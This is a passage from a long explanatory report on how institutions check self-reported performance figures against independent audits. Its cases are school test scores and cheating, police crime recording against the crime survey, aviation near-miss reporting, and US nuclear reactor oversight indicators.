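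The gap is an average over many states, and NAEP is much less informative about a single state. reardon and colleagues estimate that states' two-year NAEP trends have a reliability of 0.45, meaning that 45 per cent of the variation between the measured trends reflects real differences. Most of the rest comes from testing only a sample of pupils. If the average state did not change and one state's measured score rose by 0.10 standard deviations, the best estimate of that state's true gain from NAEP alone would be 0.45 × 0.10, or 0.045. In some cases a state's own test, though biased, predicts its true NAEP trend better than the measured NAEP trend does, because states test nearly every pupil. A sharp rise like Kentucky's in the early 1990s is hard to dismiss as noise, but a smaller case of inflation could easily go undetected in two years of NAEP data.

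Comparisons can also mislead if they use the percentage of pupils who pass. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that many studies mistake a difference in pass marks for a difference in trends. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.1 standard deviations on both tests. The share passing rises from 50 to 54 per cent on a test with its pass mark at the average, but only from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent on a test with its pass mark 1.5 standard deviations higher. The first test seems to show almost three times as much progress, although pupils improved equally on both.

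### Cheating in Chicago

Scores can be inflated without dishonesty, but some teachers do cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools, using third- to seventh-grade pupils' results on a standard test, the Iowa Test. Their method combines two signs that a teacher or administrator has altered answer sheets: an unexpected jump or fall in a class's scores, and a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils giving an identical run of them. Either can occur without cheating, since a good teacher may produce a large gain and pupils taught the same mistake will repeat it, but the two seldom occur together by chance.

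Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because some cheating, such as giving pupils extra time, may leave no odd pattern in the answers. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt single out "bright line rules", which are fixed cut-offs such as England's eight-minute ambulance target.

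Statistical analysis can raise suspicion of cheating but cannot confirm it, so Chicago checked the results with a second test. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the school system used the analysis to choose more than 100 classrooms and retested them in spring 2002. Under close monitoring, scores in the suspected classrooms fell sharply. Retesting every classroom in the city would have cost far more. By using a cheap analysis of existing data to decide where to run the expensive retest, Chicago could confirm individual cases, which NAEP's design does not allow.

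### League tables in Wales

After devolution, Wales abolished the school performance tables it had shared with England, which kept them. In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth compared how results changed in the two countries, the same method researchers used for English and Scottish waiting times. They found that abolition markedly reduced the effectiveness of Welsh schools relative to English ones. This is evidence against concluding from Kentucky and Chicago that schools would do better if governments stopped publishing their results.

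Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect. As with the Wisconsin hospitals, fear for reputation would explain this, because schools near the top have little to fear. An earlier version of the study also tested whether ending the tables had made Welsh schools less socially segregated, as might happen if tables encourage schools and parents to compete over pupils. Burgess and colleagues found no systematic sign that it had. In a University of Bristol policy brief, *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, Bevan and Wilson discuss these results alongside the evidence from hospitals and argue that publication improves both services.

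The study measured pupils' progress by their examination results, which the English tables also published, so part of the English advantage could be score inflation. It seems unlikely that all of it is, but only a low-stakes test of the same pupils could show how much. The Welsh evidence is a good argument for publishing results, but it gives little reason to trust them without a second measure.

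### Two counts of crime

England and Wales count crime in two ways. *Police-recorded crime* consists of offences that come to police attention and that officers record under Home Office rules. For the *Crime Survey for England and Wales*, which has run since 1981, interviewers ask people aged 16 and over in a sample of private households what crimes they have experienced in the past year, including any they did not report. A police force can lower its recorded crime by leaving reports out, but this doesn't change what victims tell interviewers.

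By the early 2010s the two counts had been diverging for about a decade, and official statisticians suspected that the police figures were too low. Andrew Dilnot, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee of long-standing concern that nobody had regularly audited the police data since 2007–08. Serving and former officers also told the committee that some forces routinely manipulated their figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

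In January 2014 the Authority removed the "National Statistics" designation, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime. To get it back, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted*, statisticians working with the Home Office and the police inspectorate would have to show that the underlying data and the continuing audits were good enough. In *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, the national statistician, Pullinger (2015), reported good progress on the Authority's 16 requirements. More than a decade later the police figures still lack the designation.

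### The 2014 inspection

The survey could suggest that crimes were missing from police records, but not at what stage they went missing. A victim might never have called the police, or the police might have ignored the report. To measure the second problem directly, the police inspectorate took a sample of 6,880 crimes reported to the 43 forces and checked whether each one appeared in the records.

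HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014) estimated that police forces had failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancelled crime records and found that 664 should have been kept, including more than 200 for rape.

The inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation and followed up allegations, but found little firm evidence of it. Some forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. Public Sector Executive reports that in the inspectorate's survey of over 17,000 officers and staff, 39 per cent of those responsible for recording decisions described performance and other pressures. Many errors had other causes. In a summary of the findings, Russell Webster attributes 21 per cent of them to staff who did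 not know the rules and almost a quarter to poor supervision.

Officers had classified 96 per cent of the recorded crimes correctly, so they were seldom passing off serious offences as minor ones. Most of the errors occurred earlier, when someone decided whether to record a crime at all. An audit of existing records alone would have given the police a good result.

### Why recorded violence rose

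After 2014 the police recorded much more of the crime that people reported. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by HMICFRS (the same inspectorate under a later name), estimates that forces recorded 94.8 per cent of it in 2023–25. The inspectorate's current figure for 2014 is 80.5 per cent. For violence, the share rose from 66.9 to 93.6 per cent.

The police used to record 669 of every 1,000 violent crimes that people reported, and now record 936. That improvement would have raised recorded violent crime by 40 per cent even with no change in the number of attacks.

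The survey showed a fall instead. In its October 2026 bulletin, the Office for National Statistics estimates 939,000 violent incidents in the year to June 2026, 36 per cent fewer than a decade earlier. Police-recorded violence increased greatly over roughly the same period, which the Office attributes mainly to better recording. Other changes also contributed. From 2017 until a review in 2023, for example, officers had to record two crimes where stalking, harassment or coercive behaviour accompanied another offence.

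### When the audit has stakes of its own

The inspectorate now grades each force on its crime recording, from "outstanding" to "inadequate", and this appears to have worked. All nine forces interviewed for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) said that inspections had been instrumental in improving their standards.

But forces have also treated the grade as a target. Several people told the regulator that some forces had an attitude of "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". An audit that looked only for missing crimes would have rewarded this over-recording. The inspectorate has since estimated that about 2.3 per cent of recorded crimes should not be in the records, and it uses this figure to correct its estimate of what is missing. Forces recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025, and removing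 2.3 per cent leaves about 5.19 million. If those are 94.8 per cent of the crimes that forces should have recorded, the full number is about 5.47 million, and roughly 285,000 are missing.

Individual forces differed from the national average, recording between 86.4 and 98.1 per cent of crime in the audits of 2021 to 2025. Inspectors also examined reports that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour directed at a particular person, and found that forces had recorded only 51.9 per cent of the crimes among them. Inspectors had warned in their 2014 inspection that such files, which their main sample did not cover, might contain unrecorded crimes.

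### The two series in 2026

The survey has had problems too. The pandemic halted face-to-face interviews, so there are no comparable estimates for the years to March 2021 and March 2022. The survey then lost its accreditation (formerly called National Statistics designation) because of low response rates, and the regulator reviewed it in October 2024. It has since regained accreditation, but police-recorded crime statistics still lack it. In its 2024 review, the regulator expressed more confidence in the police data than before, but also noted a new, unexplained divergence from the survey.

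The Office for National Statistics does not treat either series as the correct one. It chooses between them by type of crime.

| Crime, year to June 2026 | Survey estimate | Police records | Preferred for trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 2.7 million | 1.6 million | Survey |
| Violence with or without injury | 939,000 | 1.34 million | Survey |
| Criminal damage | 656,000 | 435,000 | Survey |
| Robbery | 54,000 | 88,000 | Police |
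| Homicide | Not covered | 512 | Police |

In the row for violence, the police figure is higher than the survey figure, even though the survey includes unreported crimes. This is because police records include children under 16 and people in institutions, whom the survey leaves out, and many victims of domestic violence do not disclose it to an interviewer. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the total amount of violence. It can still track the trend as long as the part it misses stays roughly constant, but that assumption cannot be tested with the survey alone.

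Police figures can mislead even for crimes where statisticians prefer them. Recorded robbery increased by 10 per cent in the year to June 2026, although robbery of personal property fell by 7 per cent. The increase came from robbery of businesses, which rose by 67 per cent after the Home Office clarified in April 2025 that a thief who threatens shop staff has committed robbery.

### Costs and limits

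A sample large enough to measure common events well may be too small to measure rare ones. The survey's 54,000 robberies amount to about one for every 900 adults. If it interviewed 30,000 people, it would find about 33 robberies, and chance could move that number up or down by 11, or a third. It would also find about 575 violent incidents, which chance would move by only about 8 per cent. These margins are optimistic because they assume that incidents are independent, and the margin on a change between two years is wider still, so the survey could miss a real increase of a quarter in robbery. A household survey can't measure homicide, because the victims can't be interviewed and because, at 8.3 per million people, it is too rare.

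Audit measures are also slow. The survey estimates published in October 2026 came from interviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and each interview covered the previous 12 months, so some of the crimes were more than two years old when the figures appeared. NAEP results come out only every two years. Police records are quicker and can show a new problem before the survey does.

Checking records is also expensive. In 2014 the inspectorate decided that a sample large enough to judge each force separately would cost too much. It later did judge each force separately, but its next round of inspections took from 2016 to 2020. The statistics regulator points out that between inspections neither the inspectorate nor the Home Office knows how accurately a force is recording crime.

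A survey of victims counts only crimes that victims know about and are willing to describe. It also leaves out shops and other businesses, residents of care homes and prisons, and offences without a specific victim, such as drug possession. The survey lets people answer questions about domestic abuse privately, and 9.6 per cent said they had experienced it in the year to March 2026, up from 7.8 per cent a year before. However, the questionnaire had also changed, which probably affected the size of the increase.

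The survey can also miss categories of crime for years because nobody has thought to ask about them. It has comparable figures for fraud and computer misuse only from the year to March 2017. These now make up more than half of the 9.7 million incidents in its headline total, so the long fall in crime it recorded from the mid-1990s applies only to the older kinds of crime.

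## Incident reporting in aviation

The United States can go years without a fatal airline crash, so a regulator that counted only crashes would learn little about whether flying was becoming more dangerous. Aviation authorities therefore also collect reports of *near misses*, events that did no harm but could plausibly have done so. The pilots and air traffic controllers involved usually know the most about a near miss, but they may also have caused it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and also employs controllers, has tried both blaming people for their mistakes and protecting those who report them.

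### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

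The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation were wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The FAA funded the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

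NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles reports, which pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else involved in aviation can send online or by post. Two analysts who have worked in such jobs screen each report within five working days. If it describes a fixable hazard, such as a misleading chart, they send an alert without names to the organisation responsible. They group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed analysis, during which they may telephone the reporter. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA can no longer trace it to its author.

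Reporters have two kinds of protection. First, FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The pilot can use the returned strip to prove that the report was made in time.

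Neither confidentiality nor the waiver covers accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any such report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The waiver also excludes events that reveal a lack of competence. The FAA says that nobody's confidentiality has been breached since NASA took over the program.

### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected up to 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting schemes. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

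The people who run the system warn against using these numbers to measure danger. NASA's *Controller Reports* (2008) explains that ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but that these could cover more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. One area may seem to have more near collisions than another just because its pilots are more willing to report them. The FAA also advises against using the reports to identify trends.

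The total can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. It fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of the reports rose from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, after the FAA introduced a separate reporting programme for them. NASA suggests that the counts give a minimum, since 881 reports of a problem mean that it occurred at least 881 times. But NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports, so even this minimum is not fully reliable.

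If a rise in incident reports is taken as evidence of honesty and a fall as evidence of safety, the count can never indicate a problem. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomes a surge in reports in 2023 as a sign that people are willing to come forward. When reports to a similar programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gave improved safety as one possible explanation, though it acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part.

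The reports are much more useful when someone reads them one at a time. After one ASRS alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed piece of pavement for a taxiway. The airport did not need to know how often pilots had made that mistake to see that the marking was poor.

### Misclassified errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

Near airports, controllers must normally keep aircraft at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a controller let two aircraft come closer than 90 per cent of the minimum, the FAA called it an *operational error*. The agency treated these errors as a measure of performance and set a national limit on serious ones, which was 2.15 per million operations in the 2008 fiscal year. Each facility investigated its own errors, and its managers could retrain the controller responsible or remove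 them from duty.

Whistleblowers twice complained about the facility that handles approaches to Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Both times, the office of the independent inspector general at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, investigated. In 2005 it found that supervisors had for years taken controllers' word for whether they had made an error, instead of replaying the radar recordings as FAA policy required. The facility's new manager ordered staff to replay every suspected error.

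The DOT Office of Inspector General's *OIG Investigation* (2008) found that managers had then started investigating events properly but misclassifying the results. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they wrongly blamed pilots for 39 events and labeled another 23 "non-events". Of these 62 events, 52 were operational errors, 15 of them serious. The first investigation had fixed the step in the reporting chain where someone notices an error, but errors were then lost at the next step, classification.

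The facility had three radar sensors, whose readings could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often used a reading that showed enough separation instead of the one the controller had been looking at. They also closed cases on the grounds that the controller and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, although recordings showed they had done so afterwards. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction over events that managers had misclassified.

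The investigators found that from March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 events (25 per cent) that Dallas managers blamed on pilots were really controllers' errors, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3 per cent) at similar facilities.

The investigators thought the managers' misclassification was intentional but could not identify a motive. They found no instruction from senior officials and no evidence that pay was responsible. Fewer operational errors did count towards staff pay rises, but only as one of 30 national targets, which a single facility could hardly affect. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Reputation may also have mattered. In August 2007, when the investigation was already under way, the FAA named Dallas its large facility of the year for the region, partly because of its low number of errors.

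The Dallas case is therefore strong evidence that a facility should not classify its own errors, but weaker evidence that the national target caused the problem, because other facilities had the same target and misclassified far fewer events. Supervision was also poor. After the first investigation, the FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections but made the last one in June 2005. It then had the facility assess itself, which reported "100% compliance".

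### Protected reports and automatic detection

In April 2008 the FAA responded to the findings by announcing that controllers would be able to report their own mistakes without penalty. One official told The Washington Times (2008) that this would help "remove a punitive safety culture". The Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) began that July and covered every air traffic facility by October 2010.

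The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) describes how the FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) handles reports from controllers. Analysts remove the controller's name from each report and pass it to a committee of three: an FAA manager, a representative of the controllers' union and a member of the FAA's safety oversight office. All three must agree on what to do. Once they accept a report, the FAA cannot discipline the controller, though the committee can recommend training. The programme excludes gross negligence and illegal activity. It had collected more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011.

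The FAA was also installing software that uses radar data to detect when aircraft near airports come too close to each other. Centres handling high-altitude traffic had used automatic detection for years, but most facilities near airports had relied on controllers to report their own errors. By January 2012 the new software was running at 189 sites, according to The Durango Herald, and it increased the data the FAA collected tenfold.

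| Fiscal year | Recorded events | Change in reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,349 | ATSAP begins in July |
| 2009 | 1,234 | ATSAP expands |
| 2010 | 1,887 | ATSAP expands |
| 2011 | 1,895 | ATSAP covers all facilities |
| 2012 | 4,394 | Automatic detection at 189 sites |

The FAA had predicted the 2012 increase and, according to Aviation Today's *Incidents of airplanes flying too close together doubled in 2012* (2013), attributed it to the new software. This is plausible because the software records events that people previously had to report. The 2012 figure also probably covers more kinds of event. Until 2011 the series counted only errors that the FAA attributed to controllers, whereas CNN's *US aircraft near misses more than double* (2013) describes the 4,394 as cases in which planes came too close together; only 41 of them were high-risk.

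The increase of 53 per cent in 2010 is harder to explain. The FAA said it was mostly due to better reporting, such as through ATSAP. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) doubted this, because errors had also risen by 39 per cent, from 353 to 489, at the high-altitude centres, where detection was already automatic. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in southern California that the FAA had allowed under a waiver. The agency revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified the landings as errors.

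Outside the high-altitude centres, recorded errors rose from 881 to 1,398, or to 1,251 without the reclassified landings. The lower figure is an increase of 42 per cent, only slightly more than the 39 per cent at the centres. If better reporting had caused most of the rise, the increase should have been much steeper outside the centres, where facilities had relied on controllers to report their own errors. This comparison is rough, because the two kinds of facility handle different traffic, so their errors need not rise together, and some changes in counting affected both. For example, the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's faulty repetition of an instruction. But the most severe errors, which are hard to overlook, also increased, from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The inspector general was probably right that part of the rise was real.

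The apparent stability in 2011 is also doubtful. That August, 157 aircraft took off or landed at Charlotte while a disabled plane was too close to the runway. The FAA first classified these events as runway incursions, then decided that they were not incidents. If it had counted them, the total would have risen by about 9 per cent that year instead of staying flat.

Automatic detection did not give the FAA a complete count either, because someone still had to check each alert. Staff investigated only those where aircraft had kept less than 70 per cent of the required separation. The FAA had moved investigations away from the facilities, as the inspector general had urged after Dallas, but this left 16 people to do work that at least 300 had previously done part-time. The FAA expected 600 to 900 additional reports a day once it reviewed the data from every site.

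The FAA also changed its target in 2011, to no more than 20 high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation. A facility could improve its figure under the old target by leaving out errors, whereas recording more minor losses improves the new figure. Suppose there are 40 high-risk events among 1,600 recorded losses, or 25 per 1,000, which misses the target. If better detection adds 1,600 minor losses, the rate falls to 12.5 and the FAA meets the target with the same 40 high-risk events. The actual rate in 2011 was 24.5, and the 2012 figures work out at about 9. The new target removes the reason to hide minor losses, but the rate does not measure whether flying has become safer, and staff could still improve it by grading a high-risk event as minor.

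### Objections to protected reporting

Protecting people who report incidents can shelter some who should face consequences. One ATSAP committee accepted a report about a controller who had watched a video player on duty, conduct that the inspector general considered a matter for management. Another refused a manager's request to retrain a controller responsible for a serious loss of separation between a small plane and a Boeing 737. The committee's reason was that the controller had no history of poor performance, but the controller had held their first certification for only eight days. In fiscal year 2011, committees assigned training in 108 of about 8,500 cases, or 1.3 per cent. The inspector general warned that people might come to see ATSAP as an "amnesty program".

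The controllers' union, NATCA, replied in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that much of the information might otherwise have remained unknown. This is a good answer for the 5,300 or so of the 8,500 reports that described events missing from the FAA's official records, because without protection the FAA would probably have had neither the report nor anyone to discipline. It is weaker for the other 3,200, where protection may have prevented the FAA from acting on something it already knew, although some of those events may have been in the records only because a controller had admitted to them.

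Confidentiality also makes the reports less useful. ATSAP committees did not check reports of events unknown to management, because contacting the facility would have exposed the controller. One facility manager asked for data about local errors and received a version too heavily redacted to analyze.

A survey of randomly chosen pilots could in principle correct for the bias in voluntary reports, as the crime survey does for police records. NASA ran such a survey, but the National Academies found that some questions were vague and that the questionnaires combined very different parts of the industry. NASA also asked pilots for details they could not have known without analysing the flight afterwards.

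Analysts may also lack the time to study the reports they receive. Some years ago the director of ASRS told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997, and that staff read every report but fully processed only 20 per cent. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. Many reports describe minor or familiar problems, so that ratio is not necessarily a failure. An official quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* credited the controllers' programme with more than 200 corrections to local procedures from over 72,000 reports.

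### Acting on near misses

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Government records already showed close encounters between helicopters and airliners there, but nobody had acted on them effectively, and helicopters were still flying close to the path of landing planes. Before the TWA crash in 1974, by contrast, the warning had not reached the pilots who needed it. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026) notes that accident investigators made 33 recommendations to the FAA and the Army after the Washington collision.

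Near misses are difficult to interpret because people can take them as evidence of danger or as evidence that the safeguards work. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision, independently of air traffic control. In 2013 the FAA's process for finding high-risk events could leave out a case in which this system had prevented a collision if the aircraft had kept more than 66 per cent of the required separation. Officials at air traffic facilities objected that such a case was dangerous however far apart the aircraft were, because the controller had already failed and only the last safeguard had worked.

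Even a clear finding may not lead to action. An FAA review of its 87 most severe losses of separation found that controllers had responded poorly in 76 of them once the aircraft were too close. The reviewers recommended training controllers to recover from such situations, but the FAA left this out of its corrective action plans because it considered poor recovery "contextual".

Neither ASRS nor ATSAP committees can order anyone to fix a problem, but ATSAP committees can send a formal request for corrective action to the responsible part of the FAA, which has a process for following up. For example, reports from a Chicago facility revealed problems in telling pilots that construction had shortened a runway. The FAA responded with an order that corrected the procedure nationwide.

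## Performance indicators for US nuclear reactors

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a regulator to learn much by counting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, therefore grades plants every quarter on smaller problems, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000, combines figures that plants report with the findings of NRC inspectors, and sets in advance how the NRC responds to a bad result. Almost all of the reported figures are now good, which is partly why the NRC is cutting inspections.

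### Colours and columns

The Reactor Oversight Process replaced periodic ratings that critics considered inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* adds that the old ratings came out about once every two years and that a poor rating led to little except more observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last ten years on a watch list.

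The NRC now monitors seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. Three concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping safety systems ready, and maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material. The other four are emergency preparedness, workers' exposure to radiation, radioactive releases to the public, and security.

Plants report 17 indicators across these areas, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. They include unplanned shutdowns, coolant leakage and performance in emergency drills. The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, jointly write the rules for calculating them. Inspectors cover what the indicators miss or only partly measure. Every plant receives a minimum programme of *baseline inspections*, and at least two *resident inspectors* work full time at each site.

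Each indicator and inspection finding gets a colour. A green finding has very low safety significance, a white one low to moderate, a yellow one substantial and a red one high. For an indicator, green means expected performance. Some indicators have no yellow or red limit because the NRC could not tie them directly to data about risk. The colours determine the reactor's column in the *action matrix*, which until 2026 worked roughly as follows.

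| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2 | One or two whites in the same broad area | An extra inspection |
| 3 | Three or more whites in the same area, or one yellow | A larger extra inspection, which also examines safety culture |
| 4 | Several yellows, or one red | Close attention from NRC headquarters |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor must shut down |

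A white result leads to an inspection, so the NRC uses its indicators partly for learning. But the response is automatic and the NRC bills operators for inspectors' time, so operators have a reason to keep their indicators green. NRC officials can depart from the matrix if they think a case warrants it, but the matrix makes it harder for them to treat a plant leniently because they trust it.

### Counting shutdowns

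A *scram* is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the reactor and stop the chain reaction. Automatic systems or the crew can trigger one. Frequent scrams are a bad sign because a scram often means something else has failed, and it puts demands on other safety equipment.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) expresses unplanned scrams over the past four quarters as a rate per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year for a reactor that runs 80 per cent of the time. A reactor with two scrams in 6,500 hours scores 2 × 7,000 / 6,500, or about 2.2. The limit for green is 3.0, so this reactor is rated green. A third scram would raise its score to 3.2 and change its rating to white.

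But a scram is also the cautious response when a crew does not understand what the reactor is doing. A crew with two scrams already on record has a reason to wait and hope that a strange reading clears up. The NRC could remove that reason by not counting manual scrams, but then a crew that saw an automatic scram coming could scram the reactor manually first to keep it out of the count.

In a notice to operators, the NRC (2002) reported on a six-month trial of changes to the indicator. It continued to count both manual and automatic scrams, as did the definition in force in 2007. Other parts of the process reduce the temptation to delay a manual scram. The first two scrams in a year usually lead to no extra regulatory action, and the third leads to an inspection instead of a fine. A crew that reduces power gradually to avoid a scram may add to a separate indicator for unplanned power changes.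 Resident inspectors also observe the control room and follow up events, so they might well ask why a crew had delayed. Crews could still hesitate, and this would be hard to detect from the figures.

Operators argue about which events the indicators should count. The NRC's *Archived FAQs* (2007), a 170-page collection of questions about them, includes a case from the power company PSEG. The company did not want to count a scram because the chain reaction had already died down when the crew tripped the reactor, and it noted that tripping was the conservative way to insert the rods. Its argument had some basis, since the indicator covers only scrams while a reactor is sustaining a chain reaction. Settling such questions in public at least makes it harder for two plants to count the same event differently.

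### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had been leaking through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. The NRC explains that the leaking water evaporates and leaves the acid behind. The acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the high-pressure coolant.

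The indicators at Davis-Besse had not shown the damage. One of them covers coolant leakage, but a slow leak through a crack can stay well below the limit for years while acid builds up on the steel. The plant got its red rating only after workers had found the damage. The NRC then set up a special panel to oversee the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage had been preventable, and the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives its three reasons. The NRC, the plant's owner FirstEnergy and the industry had failed to follow up relevant experience at other plants. FirstEnergy had not ensured that safety problems got proper attention. When assessing the plant, the NRC had failed to combine information it had or could have obtained.

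GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reached similar conclusions in 2004. It found that resident inspectors knew boric acid deposits had formed on the lid and clogged air monitors, but did not recognise what this meant. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely to find evidence against that rating. Davis-Besse therefore shows the risk of relying on inspectors as well as on indicators.

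The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2004 the Commission, which heads the NRC, also directed its staff to do more about safety culture. Under the resulting *cross-cutting issues* programme, inspectors label findings by underlying cause, such as poor human performance or failure to correct known problems. The NRC flags any cause that keeps appearing at a plant, even if every finding is green. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed its organisational problems at Davis-Besse.

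### When almost everything is green

An indicator is *saturated* when nearly everyone scores near the top, so it can no longer be used to tell cases apart. The NRC's indicators are nearly saturated. Staff calculated that the average number of results outside green each year was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All the results outside green in the later decade involved a sudden disturbance in a plant's operation, such as a scram. No plant was outside green on the indicators for radiation, security or emergency preparedness in those ten years.

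One explanation is that the plants have become safer, and there is good evidence for it. NRC analysts separately count *accident precursors*, which are events or equipment faults that they rate, using risk models, as significant steps towards an accident. The NRC says this count fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, while the criteria stayed fairly constant. Scrams since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise. Scrams are hard to hide or redefine, so this improvement is probably real.

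But even if an indicator is green because plants are safe, it can still be saturated. If every driver passes a test, they may all be able to drive, but the test can't identify the worst driver. The limit of 3.0 scrams has stayed the same while scrams have halved, so a reactor must now be much worse than its peers before its indicator turns white. The NRC could lower the limit as the industry improves, but that would create a ratchet effect.

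Inspections have continued to distinguish between plants. They produced 84 findings worse than green between 2015 and 2024, although the yearly average was about 70 per cent lower than before. Some of the fall came from a change in how the NRC rated security problems, and much of the rest came from plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous.

Green findings are a less reliable measure of trends because they depend on what inspectors consider worth recording. The NRC's regions once differed widely in how many they recorded, and the total fell after the NRC gave inspectors new training in 2015. NRC staff found that from 2015 to 2020, the number of problems discovered by inspectors fell much more steeply than the number that became apparent on their own, for example when equipment failed. Safer plants should have reduced both, so much of the difference probably came from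 how inspectors applied the threshold for recording a finding. Staff therefore gave green findings less weight than scrams and precursors when they judged how much the industry had improved.

The cross-cutting programme may provide earlier warnings than the colours. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) cites an internal review of plants where the same underlying cause had recurred often enough to be flagged. Within the next year, these plants were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of column 1, and nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor.

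This measure has also become harder to trigger. In 2015 the NRC raised the number of findings needed for a flag from four in a year to six, and also allowed flags for broader categories of cause. Plants have since reached the new thresholds 18 times, compared with the 89 times they would have been flagged under the old rule. Half of those 89 flags would have lasted only one assessment period, so many may have been noise. But some inspectors complained that the thresholds were now too high for the programme to be effective.

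### The white findings that no longer add up

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise the oversight process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had already called for the agency to make its inspections more efficient. The NRC has since changed the matrix and the inspections.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 26 January approved two changes to the matrix. White results no longer accumulate, so a reactor with five in the same area stays in column 2 instead of moving to column 3. White findings that the operator identified no longer count in the matrix, although an inspector still checks that the operator has fixed the problem.

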